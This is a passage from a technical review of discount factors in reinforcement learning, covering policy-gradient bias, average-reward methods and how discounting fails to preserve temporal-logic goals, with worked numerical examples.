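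Lowering $\gamma$ improves play in Tetris, but the reason is much less certain. Petrik and Scherrer considered two explanations. The first is that lowering $\gamma$ sharply reduces the standard bound on the loss from approximation errors, which grows like $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. But they prove that the true loss grows no faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound exaggerates the benefit. The second is that approximation errors arise on every move, while a player clears a line only once every 2.5 moves on average, so discounting may remove more error than useful reward. For a true discount factor of 0.99, their calculation favours lowering $\gamma$ only if the approximation error is at least 0.4, on a scale where giving every board the same value would score 0.5.

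Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show exactly what a lower $\gamma$ does to the bootstrapping rule described earlier. If $\gamma_e$ is the true discount factor and $\alpha$ is the step size, the change in the estimated value $v(s)$ can be written as

$$\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)\bigr] = \alpha\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}r+\gamma_e v(s')-v(s)-\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}v(s)\right].$$

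The right-hand side is the same rule at the true discount factor, with larger rewards, a smaller step size and an extra term that pulls $v(s)$ towards zero. For $\gamma_e = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this term subtracts a tenth of the current estimate inside the brackets. A penalty on $v(s)^2$ would add the same term. Statisticians call such penalties regularisation and use them to stop a model from fitting noise.

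In small random grid worlds, lowering $\gamma$ reduced the error in the estimated values when data was scarce. $L_2$ regularisation, which penalises squared parameters, helped about as much while leaving $\gamma$ at its true value. Designers may therefore be able to limit overfitting without shortening the horizon.

Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots in MuJoCo on at most 200,000 steps of experience and measured undiscounted reward. At 200,000 steps, values of $\gamma$ around 0.99 worked best. With less data, lower values, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot, generally did better. The $L_2$ penalty helped more than a lower $\gamma$ in some cases and less in others.

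A lower $\gamma$ reduced errors less when the data covered the states unevenly, because the penalty is weak in rarely visited states. It helped more when the agent moved slowly through the states, since a short run then provides less information about the whole MDP. But slow movement can also mean that actions have distant consequences, which a low $\gamma$ makes the agent neglect. The grid experiments on coverage and speed measured errors in estimated values, so they don't show which effect matters more for the final policy.

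### The missing weight in policy gradients

Some algorithms don't maximise the discounted return even with perfect estimates. Policy-gradient methods describe a policy by adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and repeatedly change them in a direction meant to increase the return. Let $\psi_t = \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, the direction in which the action taken at step $t$ becomes more likely. Let $Q_\gamma(s,a)$ be the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The gradient of the expected discounted return from the start is

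$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi_t\,Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

but most implementations use

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\psi_t\,Q_\gamma(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The usual policy-gradient update discounts the rewards that follow a decision but drops the weight $\gamma^t$ on the decision itself, so late decisions count as much as early ones. The correct gradient keeps this weight. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight on a decision at step 500 is 0.0066, so an agent trained with the correct gradient learns very little from its later decisions.

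Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, pointed out that several popular algorithms omit the weight $\gamma^t$. He derived corrected versions but recommended them only when the discounted return from the start is the actual goal. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) notes that restoring $\gamma^t$ can give worse results than leaving it out, and proposes a different correction for the mismatch between discounted and undiscounted state frequencies.

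What the usual update maximises depends on the task. For some unending tasks, Thomas proves that the algorithms without the weight follow the gradient of average reward. For tasks that end, Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, show that the update equals

$$\sum_s d_\gamma(s)\,\nabla_\theta V_\gamma(s), \qquad d_\gamma(s)=\Pr(s_0=s)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\Pr(s_t=s).$$

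It includes the effect of $\theta$ on the value of each state but leaves out the effect of $\theta$ on how often the agent visits each state.

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, relates this formula to undiscounted reward. The expected reward at step $t$ is the expected value of $V_\gamma(s_t)-\gamma V_\gamma(s_{t+1})$. When these differences are added up over an episode, the value of the starting state appears once and the value of each later state appears with weight $1-\gamma$. The total is therefore

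$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]=\sum_s d_\gamma(s)V_\gamma(s).$$

Both factors on the right depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of the undiscounted total has two parts. The usual update contains only the part with $\nabla_\theta V_\gamma$ and omits the other, which is proportional to $1-\gamma$. Tang and colleagues derive a more general version in which the total on the left is also discounted, but with a factor higher than $\gamma$.

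### An update that is not a gradient

Nota and Thomas prove that the usual update may not be the gradient of any function at all. In their counterexample, the agent first chooses between stopping and going on. If it goes on, it chooses between a reward of 1 and nothing, and then the task ends. The probability of going on is $\sigma(\theta_1)$ and that of taking the reward is $\sigma(\theta_2)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The usual update has components

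$$F_1=\gamma\,\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma(\theta_2), \qquad F_2=\sigma(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2).$$

$F$ is not the gradient of a smooth function for any $\gamma$ below one. If it were, the derivative of $F_1$ with respect to $\theta_2$ would equal the derivative of $F_2$ with respect to $\theta_1$, but they differ by $(1-\gamma)\sigma'(\theta_1)\sigma'(\theta_2)$, which is positive. Including the weight $\gamma^t$ would multiply $F_2$ by $\gamma$ and remove the difference.

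In this example the agent still learns to go on and take the reward, because both components are always positive. Another example shows that the usual update can also lead to the worst possible policy. The agent makes two decisions that affect its reward, but a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing action A in both:

| Action | Reward at the first decision | Reward at the second decision | Final reward |
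|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | 100 if A was the second choice |
| B | −1 | 2 | −100 if B was the second choice |

Always choosing A gives a total of 99 and always choosing B gives −99. A myopic agent, with $\gamma = 0$, should also choose A, because only the first reward counts. But the usual update adds $2p(1-p)$ from the first decision and $-4p(1-p)$ from the second. The sum is always negative, so training pushes the agent towards always choosing B, which is the worst policy with or without discounting. If the update weighted each decision's term by $\gamma^t$, the second term would be zero and the agent would learn to choose A.

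The same thing can happen at $\gamma = 0.99$ with longer delays. Suppose the second decision comes 100 steps after the first, and the final reward 500 steps after that. At the second decision, the final reward of 100 is worth only 0.66, so choosing A there is worth −1.34 and choosing B 1.34. In the usual update, this outweighs A's advantage at the first decision, so the update again leads to B. In the discounted return from the start, however, the second decision counts only 0.37 times as much, so always choosing A is worth 0.51 and always choosing B −0.51.

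The result depends on the two decisions sharing a parameter. Nota and Thomas point out that this is common with neural networks and when an agent can't tell its states apart. All eight algorithms they reviewed from stable-baselines, a popular software library, left out the explicit weight. Only one of the original papers mentioned this, and two gave incorrect formulas for the gradient.

In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas explain that their theorem concerns updates that use exact values and add up over whole episodes under the current policy. It doesn't directly cover algorithms that reuse old experience, or PPO, which maximises a temporary objective for each batch of data. Algorithms that omit the weight have also worked well in practice, and Nota and Thomas consider the reason an open question.

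Nota's formula gives one way to repair the update. The update's error is at most a constant times $1-\gamma$, so a designer can shrink it by raising $\gamma$ towards one while reducing the step size. For example, update $i$ could use a step size of $1/i$ and $\gamma = 1-1/i$. The gradient of the undiscounted total then converges to zero if the task has finitely many states and a maximum length, and the policy changes smoothly with its parameters. This guarantee is only local, so the agent may still settle on a policy that is far from the best.

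### Function approximation in tasks that never end

Most large problems have too many states for an agent to store a separate action or value for each, so designers use function approximation, such as a neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states. Naik and colleagues argue that discounting then fails to define a best policy in an unending task. Under discounting, a policy is normally called optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any state. Every finite MDP has such a policy, but the agent may be unable to represent it.

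For instance, suppose an agent alternates between two rooms that look identical to it, so it must use the same action in both. Action A earns 3 in room 1 and nothing in room 2. Action B earns nothing in room 1 and 2 in room 2. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are:

| Policy | Value from room 1 | Value from room 2 | Average over visits | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
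| Always B | 1.33 | 2.67 | 2 | 1 |

Neither policy is better in both rooms. Naik and colleagues propose weighting the value of each state by how often the policy visits it. By the identity used earlier to bound the long-run loss, this average equals the reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$, so $\gamma$ does not affect the ranking, and always choosing A ranks higher.

A designer can also rank policies by their discounted value from the agent's starting state. This gives each policy a single number even with function approximation, and the ranking still depends on $\gamma$. If the agent starts in room 2, always choosing B is best for $\gamma$ below 2/3 and always choosing A is best above it.

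Naik and colleagues rejected this objective for unending tasks because it gives too much weight to early rewards and to starting states that the agent may never visit again. Their criticism is convincing if the designer cares about long-run reward. But if $\gamma$ reflects a real chance that the process will end, the extra weight on early rewards is appropriate. Discounting can therefore define a proper optimisation problem, but it may not match the designer's goal.

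### Learning average reward directly

Average-reward algorithms avoid the discount factor by learning how much better or worse each action is than the long-run average. Differential Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $\bar g$ of the average reward and a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action. After each step it calculates

$$\delta=r-\bar g+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

and moves both $Q(s,a)$ and $\bar g$ a small distance in the direction of $\delta$. In the workshop, the best average reward is 2. Relative to that, the old machine loses 1 on every step forever, while building loses 2 per step for only $d$ steps. Once the estimates are accurate, the agent builds the better machine however long it takes. It still has to finish building at least once during training to discover the higher reward.

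*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) tested Differential Q-learning on tasks whose goals concern an agent's entire unending behaviour. Without resets, it reliably found optimal policies, including on tasks where earlier methods failed. With resets, its training time was competitive with that of earlier methods. The methods also differed in how they turned goals into rewards, so the results don't isolate the effect of discounting. Convergence proofs for such algorithms typically assume that the agent can get from any state to any other.

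Average reward alone doesn't distinguish between policies with different biases. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combines it with discounting. His algorithm estimates the average reward separately and learns

$$X_\gamma(s)=V_\gamma(s)-\frac{g}{1-\gamma}.$$

By the expansion of discounted value around $\gamma = 1$, what remains is the bias plus an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches one.

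In one of his examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a loop with rewards of 2 then 0 and a loop with rewards of 0 then 2. Both have an average reward of 1, but only the policy that always collects the 2 first has the best bias. At $\gamma = 0.999$, following that policy from the start has a discounted value of 1,000.5003, while taking the other loop once and then switching to the policy has a value of 1,000.4983. A learner would need an accuracy of about two parts in a million to tell them apart. Kazemi and colleagues describe a related problem over long horizons, where a neural network may lack the resolution to distinguish the best action from others.

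Subtracting the average reward leaves 0.5003 and 0.4983, which are much easier to represent but still close. Schneckenreither's algorithm therefore treats nearly equal values at a high $\gamma$ as ties and breaks them using a lower $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.8$, it learned values of 0.555 and 0.145, a clear difference in favour of collecting the 2 first. The algorithm still puts long-run reward first, because it uses the lower $\gamma$ only to choose between actions that are about equally good in the long run.

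This algorithm found the optimal policy in all three of Schneckenreither's test problems, including one about when to admit customers to a queue, while standard discounted learning did not. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) adapts policy gradients to the same aim by maximising average reward first and then bias. Its tests covered six environments and used policies with only two adjustable parameters. Both sets of experiments were kept small to allow comparison with exact solutions, so they don't show how well the methods work with large neural networks.

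## Why no fixed discount factor preserves temporal-logic goals

A designer must turn a temporal-logic goal, such as returning to the charging dock again and again, into rewards before using a standard discounted algorithm. For many such goals, no choice of rewards and discount factor gives a policy that maximizes the probability of satisfying the goal for every set of transition probabilities, and raising $\gamma$ sometimes makes the policy worse.

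### Four kinds of goal

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds goals out of statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is at the dock". It combines them with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that refer to time. The operators that matter most here are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, point out that several classic test problems in reinforcement learning fit these patterns:

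| Goal | Formula | Example | What a finite history can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoid b | G ¬b | Keep a pole balanced on a cart | Failure only |
| Eventually reach g | F g | Drive a weak car to the top of a hill | Success only |
| Visit g again and again | G F g | Keep returning to a dock | Neither |
| Eventually stay in g | F G g | Swing a pendulum upright and hold it there | Neither |

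The order of the operators matters. G F g means that the agent visits g infinitely often, while F G g means that from some step onwards it stays in g.

### Tracking progress with an automaton

An agent may need to remember its past to meet a temporal-logic goal. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step away from the station, the car can stay where it is or drive to the station, and it returns after each visit. If it always takes the same action when away from the station, it either never visits or visits repeatedly.

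A finite automaton can supply the missing memory. In this example it has three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one. Each state of the product MDP is a pair $(s,q)$ of an MDP state and an automaton state. When the agent acts, the MDP moves at random as before and the automaton updates according to the result. One fixed action per pair is now enough, because the agent can drive to the station if the count is zero and stay away if it is one.

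For goals about endless histories, researchers use Büchi automata, which mark some states as accepting. A history meets the goal if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) describes an automaton for F G g with three states, here called "searching", "committed" and "failed", of which only "committed" is accepting. While the automaton is in "searching", the agent can choose at any time to jump to "committed", betting that it will stay in g from then on. If the agent ever leaves g after that, the automaton moves to "failed" permanently.

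Jackermeier and Abate (2024) explain in *DeepLTL* that such an automaton exists for every LTL goal. A common approach is to give a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, then run a discounted algorithm on the product MDP.

"Eventually reach" is the central case because every LTL goal can be reduced to it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda et al., 2026) describes the reduction in two steps. The first step finds all the product states from which some policy meets the goal with probability 1. This depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The second step finds the policy with the highest chance of reaching one of those states. This does depend on the transition probabilities, and discounting can lead to the wrong policy.

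### A slow certainty against a quick gamble

Suppose an agent must eventually reach a goal state and can choose between two actions. The safe action reaches the goal with probability $q$ on each step and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The risky action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.6 and otherwise traps the agent forever. For every $q$ above zero, an agent that keeps taking the safe action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, so the safe action is the right choice.

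Now give the agent a reward of 1 on arrival, so that arriving at step $k$ is worth $\gamma^k$. The value $V$ of always taking the safe action satisfies $V = \gamma[q + (1-q)V]$, which gives

$$V_{\text{safe}} = \frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}, \qquad V_{\text{risky}} = 0.6\,\gamma.$$

| $q$ | $\gamma$ | Safe | Risky | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.497 | 0.594 | Risky |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.599 | Safe |
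| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.599 | Risky |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 0.909 | 0.600 | Safe |

Each increase in $\gamma$ solves the problem for one value of $q$, but a smaller $q$ brings it back. If the risky action succeeds with probability $c$, where $c$ is greater than $q$, the agent chooses the safe action only if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

With $c = 0.6$, the effective horizon must be about 1.5 times the average wait of $1/q$ steps. With $c = 0.99$, it must be about 99 times the average wait, because the agent gains little from choosing certainty over a gamble that nearly always succeeds.

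In any one finite MDP, a high enough $\gamma$ still works for this kind of goal. If $N$ is the number of steps until arrival, the discounted value is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, with $\gamma^N$ counted as zero if the agent never arrives. As $\gamma$ approaches one, $\gamma^N$ approaches 1 for every successful run, so the value approaches the probability of arriving. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves this limit for the best policy at each $\gamma$ as well as for a fixed policy. But the threshold, $\gamma_{\text{bw}}$ for this reward, depends on transition probabilities that a learning agent doesn't know.

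Changing the rewards doesn't remove the dependence on $q$. A penalty of 1 for falling into the trap lowers the value of the risky action to $0.2\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the agent then makes the right choice at $q = 0.001$ but not at $q = 0.0001$, where the safe action is worth only 0.09. A penalty of 2 makes the risky action's value negative, so the agent never takes it. That is a mistake if $q = 0$, because the risky action is then the only way to reach the goal.

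"Always avoid" goals have the same problem. Suppose a robot must never fall down the stairs. One route carries a 0.1% risk of a fall on every step forever, so the robot will certainly fall eventually. The other carries a 40% risk on the first step and none afterwards. With a reward of −1 for a fall and $\gamma = 0.99$, the first route is worth −0.09 and the second −0.40. The agent therefore chooses the first route, which satisfies the goal with probability 0, over the second, which satisfies it with probability 0.6.

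### The impossibility theorem

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a more complex reward cannot always avoid this problem. They let the designer choose any $\gamma$ below one and any reward machine, a finite automaton that lets the reward depend on a summary of what has happened so far. The designer knows the states, the actions, the starting state and which states are goals, but not the transition probabilities, so the choice has to work for all of them. For some sets of states and actions, whatever the designer chooses, there are transition probabilities for which a policy with the highest discounted reward does not have the highest chance of reaching the goal.

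The example with the safe and risky actions shows why. Suppose some reward machine and discount factor worked for every $q$. At $q = 0$ the safe action never reaches the goal, so the risky action must have a strictly higher discounted reward. Now suppose $q$ rises slightly. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that the discounted reward of a fixed policy is a continuous function of the transition probabilities. If the increase is small enough, the risky action therefore still has the higher reward, and the agent still takes it. But this is now the wrong choice, because the safe action's satisfaction probability has gone from 0 to 1.

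The argument works for any chance of success above zero. Even if the risky action succeeded only 1% of the time, some tiny $q$ would lead the agent to choose it over certain success, reducing its chance of success from 100% to 1%. Palasamudram and colleagues accordingly note that Alur's framework also rules out translations that always give a nearly optimal policy.

Alur and colleagues' proof bounds how small the probabilities must be. In their MDP, one action reaches the goal immediately with probability $p$ and otherwise fails permanently. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with a small probability on each step. If $p = 1$ and the agent can never leave the waiting state, the immediate action must earn more.

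For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the immediate action earns 1 more in this case, out of a possible 100. All rewards after the first 528 steps are together worth less than 0.5. If the agent has a one in 500,000 chance of leaving the waiting state at each step, the probability that it is still waiting after 528 steps is 99.9%, so its discounted reward barely changes. The immediate action then still earns more at $p = 0.9975$, although it fails once in 400 attempts and waiting always succeeds eventually.

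The proof does not require a reward machine to have finitely many states, so the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the entire history. Alur and colleagues say that a small modification extends the theorem to "always avoid" goals.

### What the designer would need to know

A known lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities would be enough to choose $\gamma$ in the example with the safe and risky actions. Suppose every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. Then $q$ is either zero or at least 0.001, and the risky action either never fails or fails at least 0.1% of the time. With a reward of 1 on arrival, an effective horizon of a million steps is long enough in every case.

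Samples alone can't provide such a limit. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove that no number of samples that depends only on the MDP's size and the desired confidence is always enough to confirm that a given policy is sure to reach its goal. If the only way forward is a transition of probability $\varepsilon$, the agent needs about $3/\varepsilon$ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Until then, its data look the same as they would if the goal were out of reach. A finite number of samples is enough if a lower limit on the transition probabilities is known.

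A deadline also removes the difficulty. If the goal must be met within $H$ steps, the designer can give a reward of 1 for success at step $H$ and no reward before then. Jothimurugan and colleagues use this to show that goals with a fixed horizon can be translated into rewards. Every success is discounted by the same factor $\gamma^H$, so any $\gamma$ above zero ranks policies correctly, although the best action may depend on the time left.

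If episodes instead end as soon as the agent succeeds, earlier successes count for more. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that, with a deadline of $H$ steps, the resulting error is at most $\xi$ if $\gamma \ge (1-\xi)^{1/H}$. For a deadline of 1,000 steps and an error of at most 0.01, this condition requires $\gamma \approx 0.99999$, an effective horizon about 100 times as long as the deadline.

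If $\gamma$ is exactly one, the expected reward on arrival is the probability of reaching the goal. But standard convergence proofs for Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state, rely on $\gamma$ being less than one to shrink the errors. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that Q-learning still converges without discounting, provided that every policy eventually reaches either the goal or a dead end. This rules out environments where the agent can stay put indefinitely. If $T$ is the longest expected time to reach the goal or a dead end from any state, the factor $1-1/T$ replaces $\gamma$ in the proof. In the example with $q = 0.01$, $T$ is 100 and the factor is 0.99. The environment determines this factor, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

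Designers may also care about time. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they prefer a policy that succeeds quickly, even if it succeeds slightly less often, and they acknowledge that the result may not have the highest satisfaction probability. Many people would choose the staircase route, with its small risk on every step, if the robot were due to retire after 100 steps. In such cases "eventually" and "always" don't accurately describe what the designer wants, and a discount can be an improvement. But $\gamma$ then has to match the trade-off the designer would make. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent prefers a 60% chance of success now to certain success after an average of 100 steps, a choice many designers would reject.

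### Rewards that count visits

In the examples so far, a high enough $\gamma$ gives the right policy once the transition probabilities are fixed. With other rewards, raising $\gamma$ can make the policy worse. Littman and colleagues describe an agent that should reach a goal without touching a bad state. Action 1 always passes through a bad state once and then reaches the goal. Action 2 reaches the goal cleanly with probability $1-p$, but with probability $p$ the agent stays in a bad state forever. Action 2 is better for every $p$ below one, because action 1 always touches a bad state and so never satisfies the task.

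Suppose the agent receives 1 for reaching the goal and $-r$ for each step in a bad state. Leaving out a common factor, the actions are worth

$$V_1 = \gamma - r, \qquad V_2 = (1-p)\gamma - \frac{p\,r}{1-\gamma},$$

so action 2 has the higher value only if

$$r\left(1-\frac{p}{1-\gamma}\right) > \gamma p.$$

Littman and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.8$. At $p = 0.1$, any penalty above 0.16 works. At $p = 0.3$, no penalty works, because the bracket is negative and a larger $r$ lowers the value of action 2 more than that of action 1. In general, a penalty can work only if $p < 1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ even a 1% risk is too much. At this discount factor, an agent stuck in the bad state receives the penalty on every later step, for a total of 100 times the penalty for a single visit, even though the designer considers one visit as bad as a hundred.

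Memory solves this particular problem. A reward machine can reward the agent only for reaching the goal without having touched a bad state. Action 1 is then worth nothing and action 2 is worth $(1-p)\gamma$, so the agent chooses correctly for any $p$ below one.

For goals that require endless visits, counting can mislead the agent even when an automaton already tracks its progress. In an example from Voloshin and colleagues, the goal is to visit an accepting state again and again. Action A leads with certainty to a cycle that passes through an accepting state on every second step. Action B leads with probability $\alpha$ to an accepting state that the agent revisits on every step, and otherwise to a dead end. A meets the goal with probability 1 and B with probability $\alpha$. With a reward of 1 per visit, the discounted values are

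$$V_A = 1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad V_B = \alpha(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}.$$

Since $1-\gamma^2 = (1-\gamma)(1+\gamma)$, the agent makes the wrong choice exactly when

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{1+\gamma}.$$

The agent chooses B for every $\alpha$ between 1/2 and 1 only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches one, not for any $\gamma$, as Voloshin and colleagues write. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, A is worth 1.33 and B 1.2, so the agent correctly chooses A. At $\gamma = 0.9$, A is worth 5.3 and B 6, so it chooses B. Their broader conclusion still holds, because for every $\gamma$ above zero there is some $\alpha$ below one at which the agent chooses wrongly. The range of these $\alpha$ values grows with $\gamma$, from $\alpha > 0.67$ at $\gamma = 0.5$ to $\alpha > 0.503$ at $\gamma = 0.99$.

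The mistake is more serious when A's cycle is slower. If the cycle passes through an accepting state only once every ten steps, the agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ chooses B whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 0.105. It may therefore accept an almost 90% chance of never meeting the goal in return for more frequent visits to accepting states.

Blackwell optimality does not solve this problem. With the original two-step cycle, A's average reward is 1/2 and B's is $\alpha$, so the Blackwell-optimal policy takes B for any $\alpha$ above 1/2. That policy maximises how often the agent visits an accepting state, but the goal requires only that the visits never stop. Voloshin and colleagues therefore stop discounting the steps between visits. Other methods make the discount depend on the state in a different way, as in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*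 (2019), or combine average reward with a suitable reward machine.

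## Discount and reward schemes built for temporal-logic goals

With a constant discount factor, an agent's return depends on when and how often it visits accepting states, but a goal such as "visit the dock again and again" depends only on whether the visits ever stop. Researchers have tried to fix this mismatch by changing the discount, the reward, the long-run objective or the goal itself. Some of these methods require facts about the environment that a learner doesn't have, and others provide no way to tell when learning has succeeded.

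### Two discount factors

In 2020 Bozkurt and colleagues proposed one discount factor for accepting states and a higher one for all other states. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, write the scheme on the product MDP as

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma_B & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \Gamma(s) = \begin{cases} \gamma_B & \text{if } s \text{ is accepting}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

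with $0 < \gamma_B < \gamma \le 1$.

Suppose first that $\gamma = 1$, so that time away from accepting states costs nothing. A history that visits accepting states forever earns $(1-\gamma_B)(1+\gamma_B+\gamma_B^2+\dots) = 1$. A history that visits them $N$ times and then never again earns $1-\gamma_B^N$. The expected return is therefore

$$V = \Pr(\text{goal met}) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-\gamma_B^N)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{goal not met}\}\bigr].$$

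The second term vanishes as $\gamma_B$ approaches one, leaving only the satisfaction probability. In the earlier choice between a certain cycle and a gamble with success probability $\alpha$, the cycle has value 1 however slow it is, and the gamble has value $\alpha$.

If $\gamma$ is below one, slow cycles lose value again. A cycle that passes through an accepting state once every $n$ steps is worth

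$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^{\,n-1}} \approx \frac{1-\gamma_B}{(1-\gamma_B)+(n-1)(1-\gamma)}.$$

For $n = 10$ and $\gamma_B = 0.99$, this is 0.92 at $\gamma = 0.9999$ but only 0.10 if $\gamma$ is barely above 0.99. So $\gamma$ has to approach one much faster than $\gamma_B$ does. Bozkurt and colleagues let both factors approach one during training, and the guarantee holds in that limit. If the factors are fixed, how close to one they need to be depends on the transition probabilities.

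### False values when waiting costs nothing

Several later methods set $\gamma = 1$. This gives the right expected return, but Xuan and colleagues point out that an algorithm may not find it. Most algorithms look for values that satisfy the Bellman equation, in which each state's value equals its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. With $\gamma = 1$, the equation can have many solutions.

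Their example has three states. From the first, one action leads to an accepting state that the agent never leaves, and the other leads to a non-accepting state that it never leaves. The equations for the two final states are

$$V_{\text{acc}} = 1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B V_{\text{acc}}, \qquad V_{\text{rej}} = V_{\text{rej}}.$$

The accepting state must have a value of 1, but any number solves the rejecting state's equation. If the algorithm settles on 2 for the rejecting state, the agent chooses the action that is certain to fail. A learner that starts all its estimates at zero happens to get this example right, because updates never change the rejecting state's estimate. One that starts with high estimates, a common way to encourage exploration, keeps the false value permanently.

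Xuan and colleagues prove that the false solutions disappear if either $\gamma < 1$ or the value is fixed at zero in every rejecting bottom component, a set of non-accepting states that the agent keeps moving around in and never leaves. A factor just below one can take many updates to remove them. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, a false value of 2 needs 6,932 full updates to fall below 1. Fixing the values at zero works immediately, but the learner has to know where the rejecting components are. Some are visible in the automaton, such as the state "failed". A room from which the robot can never reach the dock is not, because the automaton is in the same state whether the robot is trapped there or just waiting.

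### Counting time only at accepting states

The eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues is the two-factor scheme with $\gamma = 1$ and a reward of 1 in place of $1-\gamma_B$, which rescales all values equally. Only one discount factor remains, and from here on $\gamma$ denotes that factor. If $\pi_\gamma$ maximises the eventually discounted reward and $p(\pi)$ is a policy's satisfaction probability, then

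$$\max_\pi p(\pi) - p(\pi_\gamma) \;\le\; 2\ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) O.$$

$O$ is the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy can make on runs that fail to meet the goal. For $O = 10$, the bound is 0.20 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.02 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

The proof uses the inequality $1-\gamma^N \le N\ln(1/\gamma)$. It implies that $(1-\gamma)V$ is never below the satisfaction probability and exceeds it by at most $O\ln(1/\gamma)$. Voloshin and colleagues allow for this error in both of the policies they compare, which is where the 2 comes from. But since the scheme never undervalues a policy, one allowance is enough:

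$$p(\pi^*) \le (1-\gamma)V(\pi^*) \le (1-\gamma)V(\pi_\gamma) \le p(\pi_\gamma) + O\ln\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\right).$$

This halves the two numbers to 0.10 and 0.01.

How much eventual discounting helps depends on the kind of goal. For "eventually reach g", the automaton enters an accepting state when the agent reaches g and then remains in it, so failing runs contain no accepting visits. $O$ is then zero, and the agent chooses correctly for every $\gamma$ between zero and one. In the earlier choice between a slow, certain action and a 60% gamble, the slow action has value 1 and the gamble 0.6 for every $q$ above zero. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem for constant discounts, because that theorem's proof relies on discounted reward changing continuously with the transition probabilities, whereas here the value of the slow action jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as $q$ exceeds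 zero.

The scheme changes nothing for the goal "always avoid b", because every step before a failure is accepting and the agent therefore discounts every step as usual. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot in the earlier staircase example still picks the route on which it is certain to fall eventually. It picks the other route only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.9985.

Goals of repeated visits lie in between. Suppose a robot can patrol a circuit that includes an accepting state, but each round has a one in a million chance of breaking the robot permanently. $O$ is then about a million. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the circuit has a scaled value of 0.9999, so the robot prefers it to a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9, even though the circuit is certain to fail eventually. The preference reverses only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.999991. Voloshin and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which $O$ is infinite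 and some failing policies are "indistinguishable from actual probability-optimal policies until the heat death of the universe". In a finite MDP $O$ is always finite, but it can be arbitrarily large if the transition probabilities have no lower limit.

The experiments test a second idea, which is to replay each experience as if the automaton had been in each of its other states. This sped up learning on every task except a driving simulation. The experiments don't compare eventual discounting with ordinary discounting.

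### Choosing the numbers from known limits

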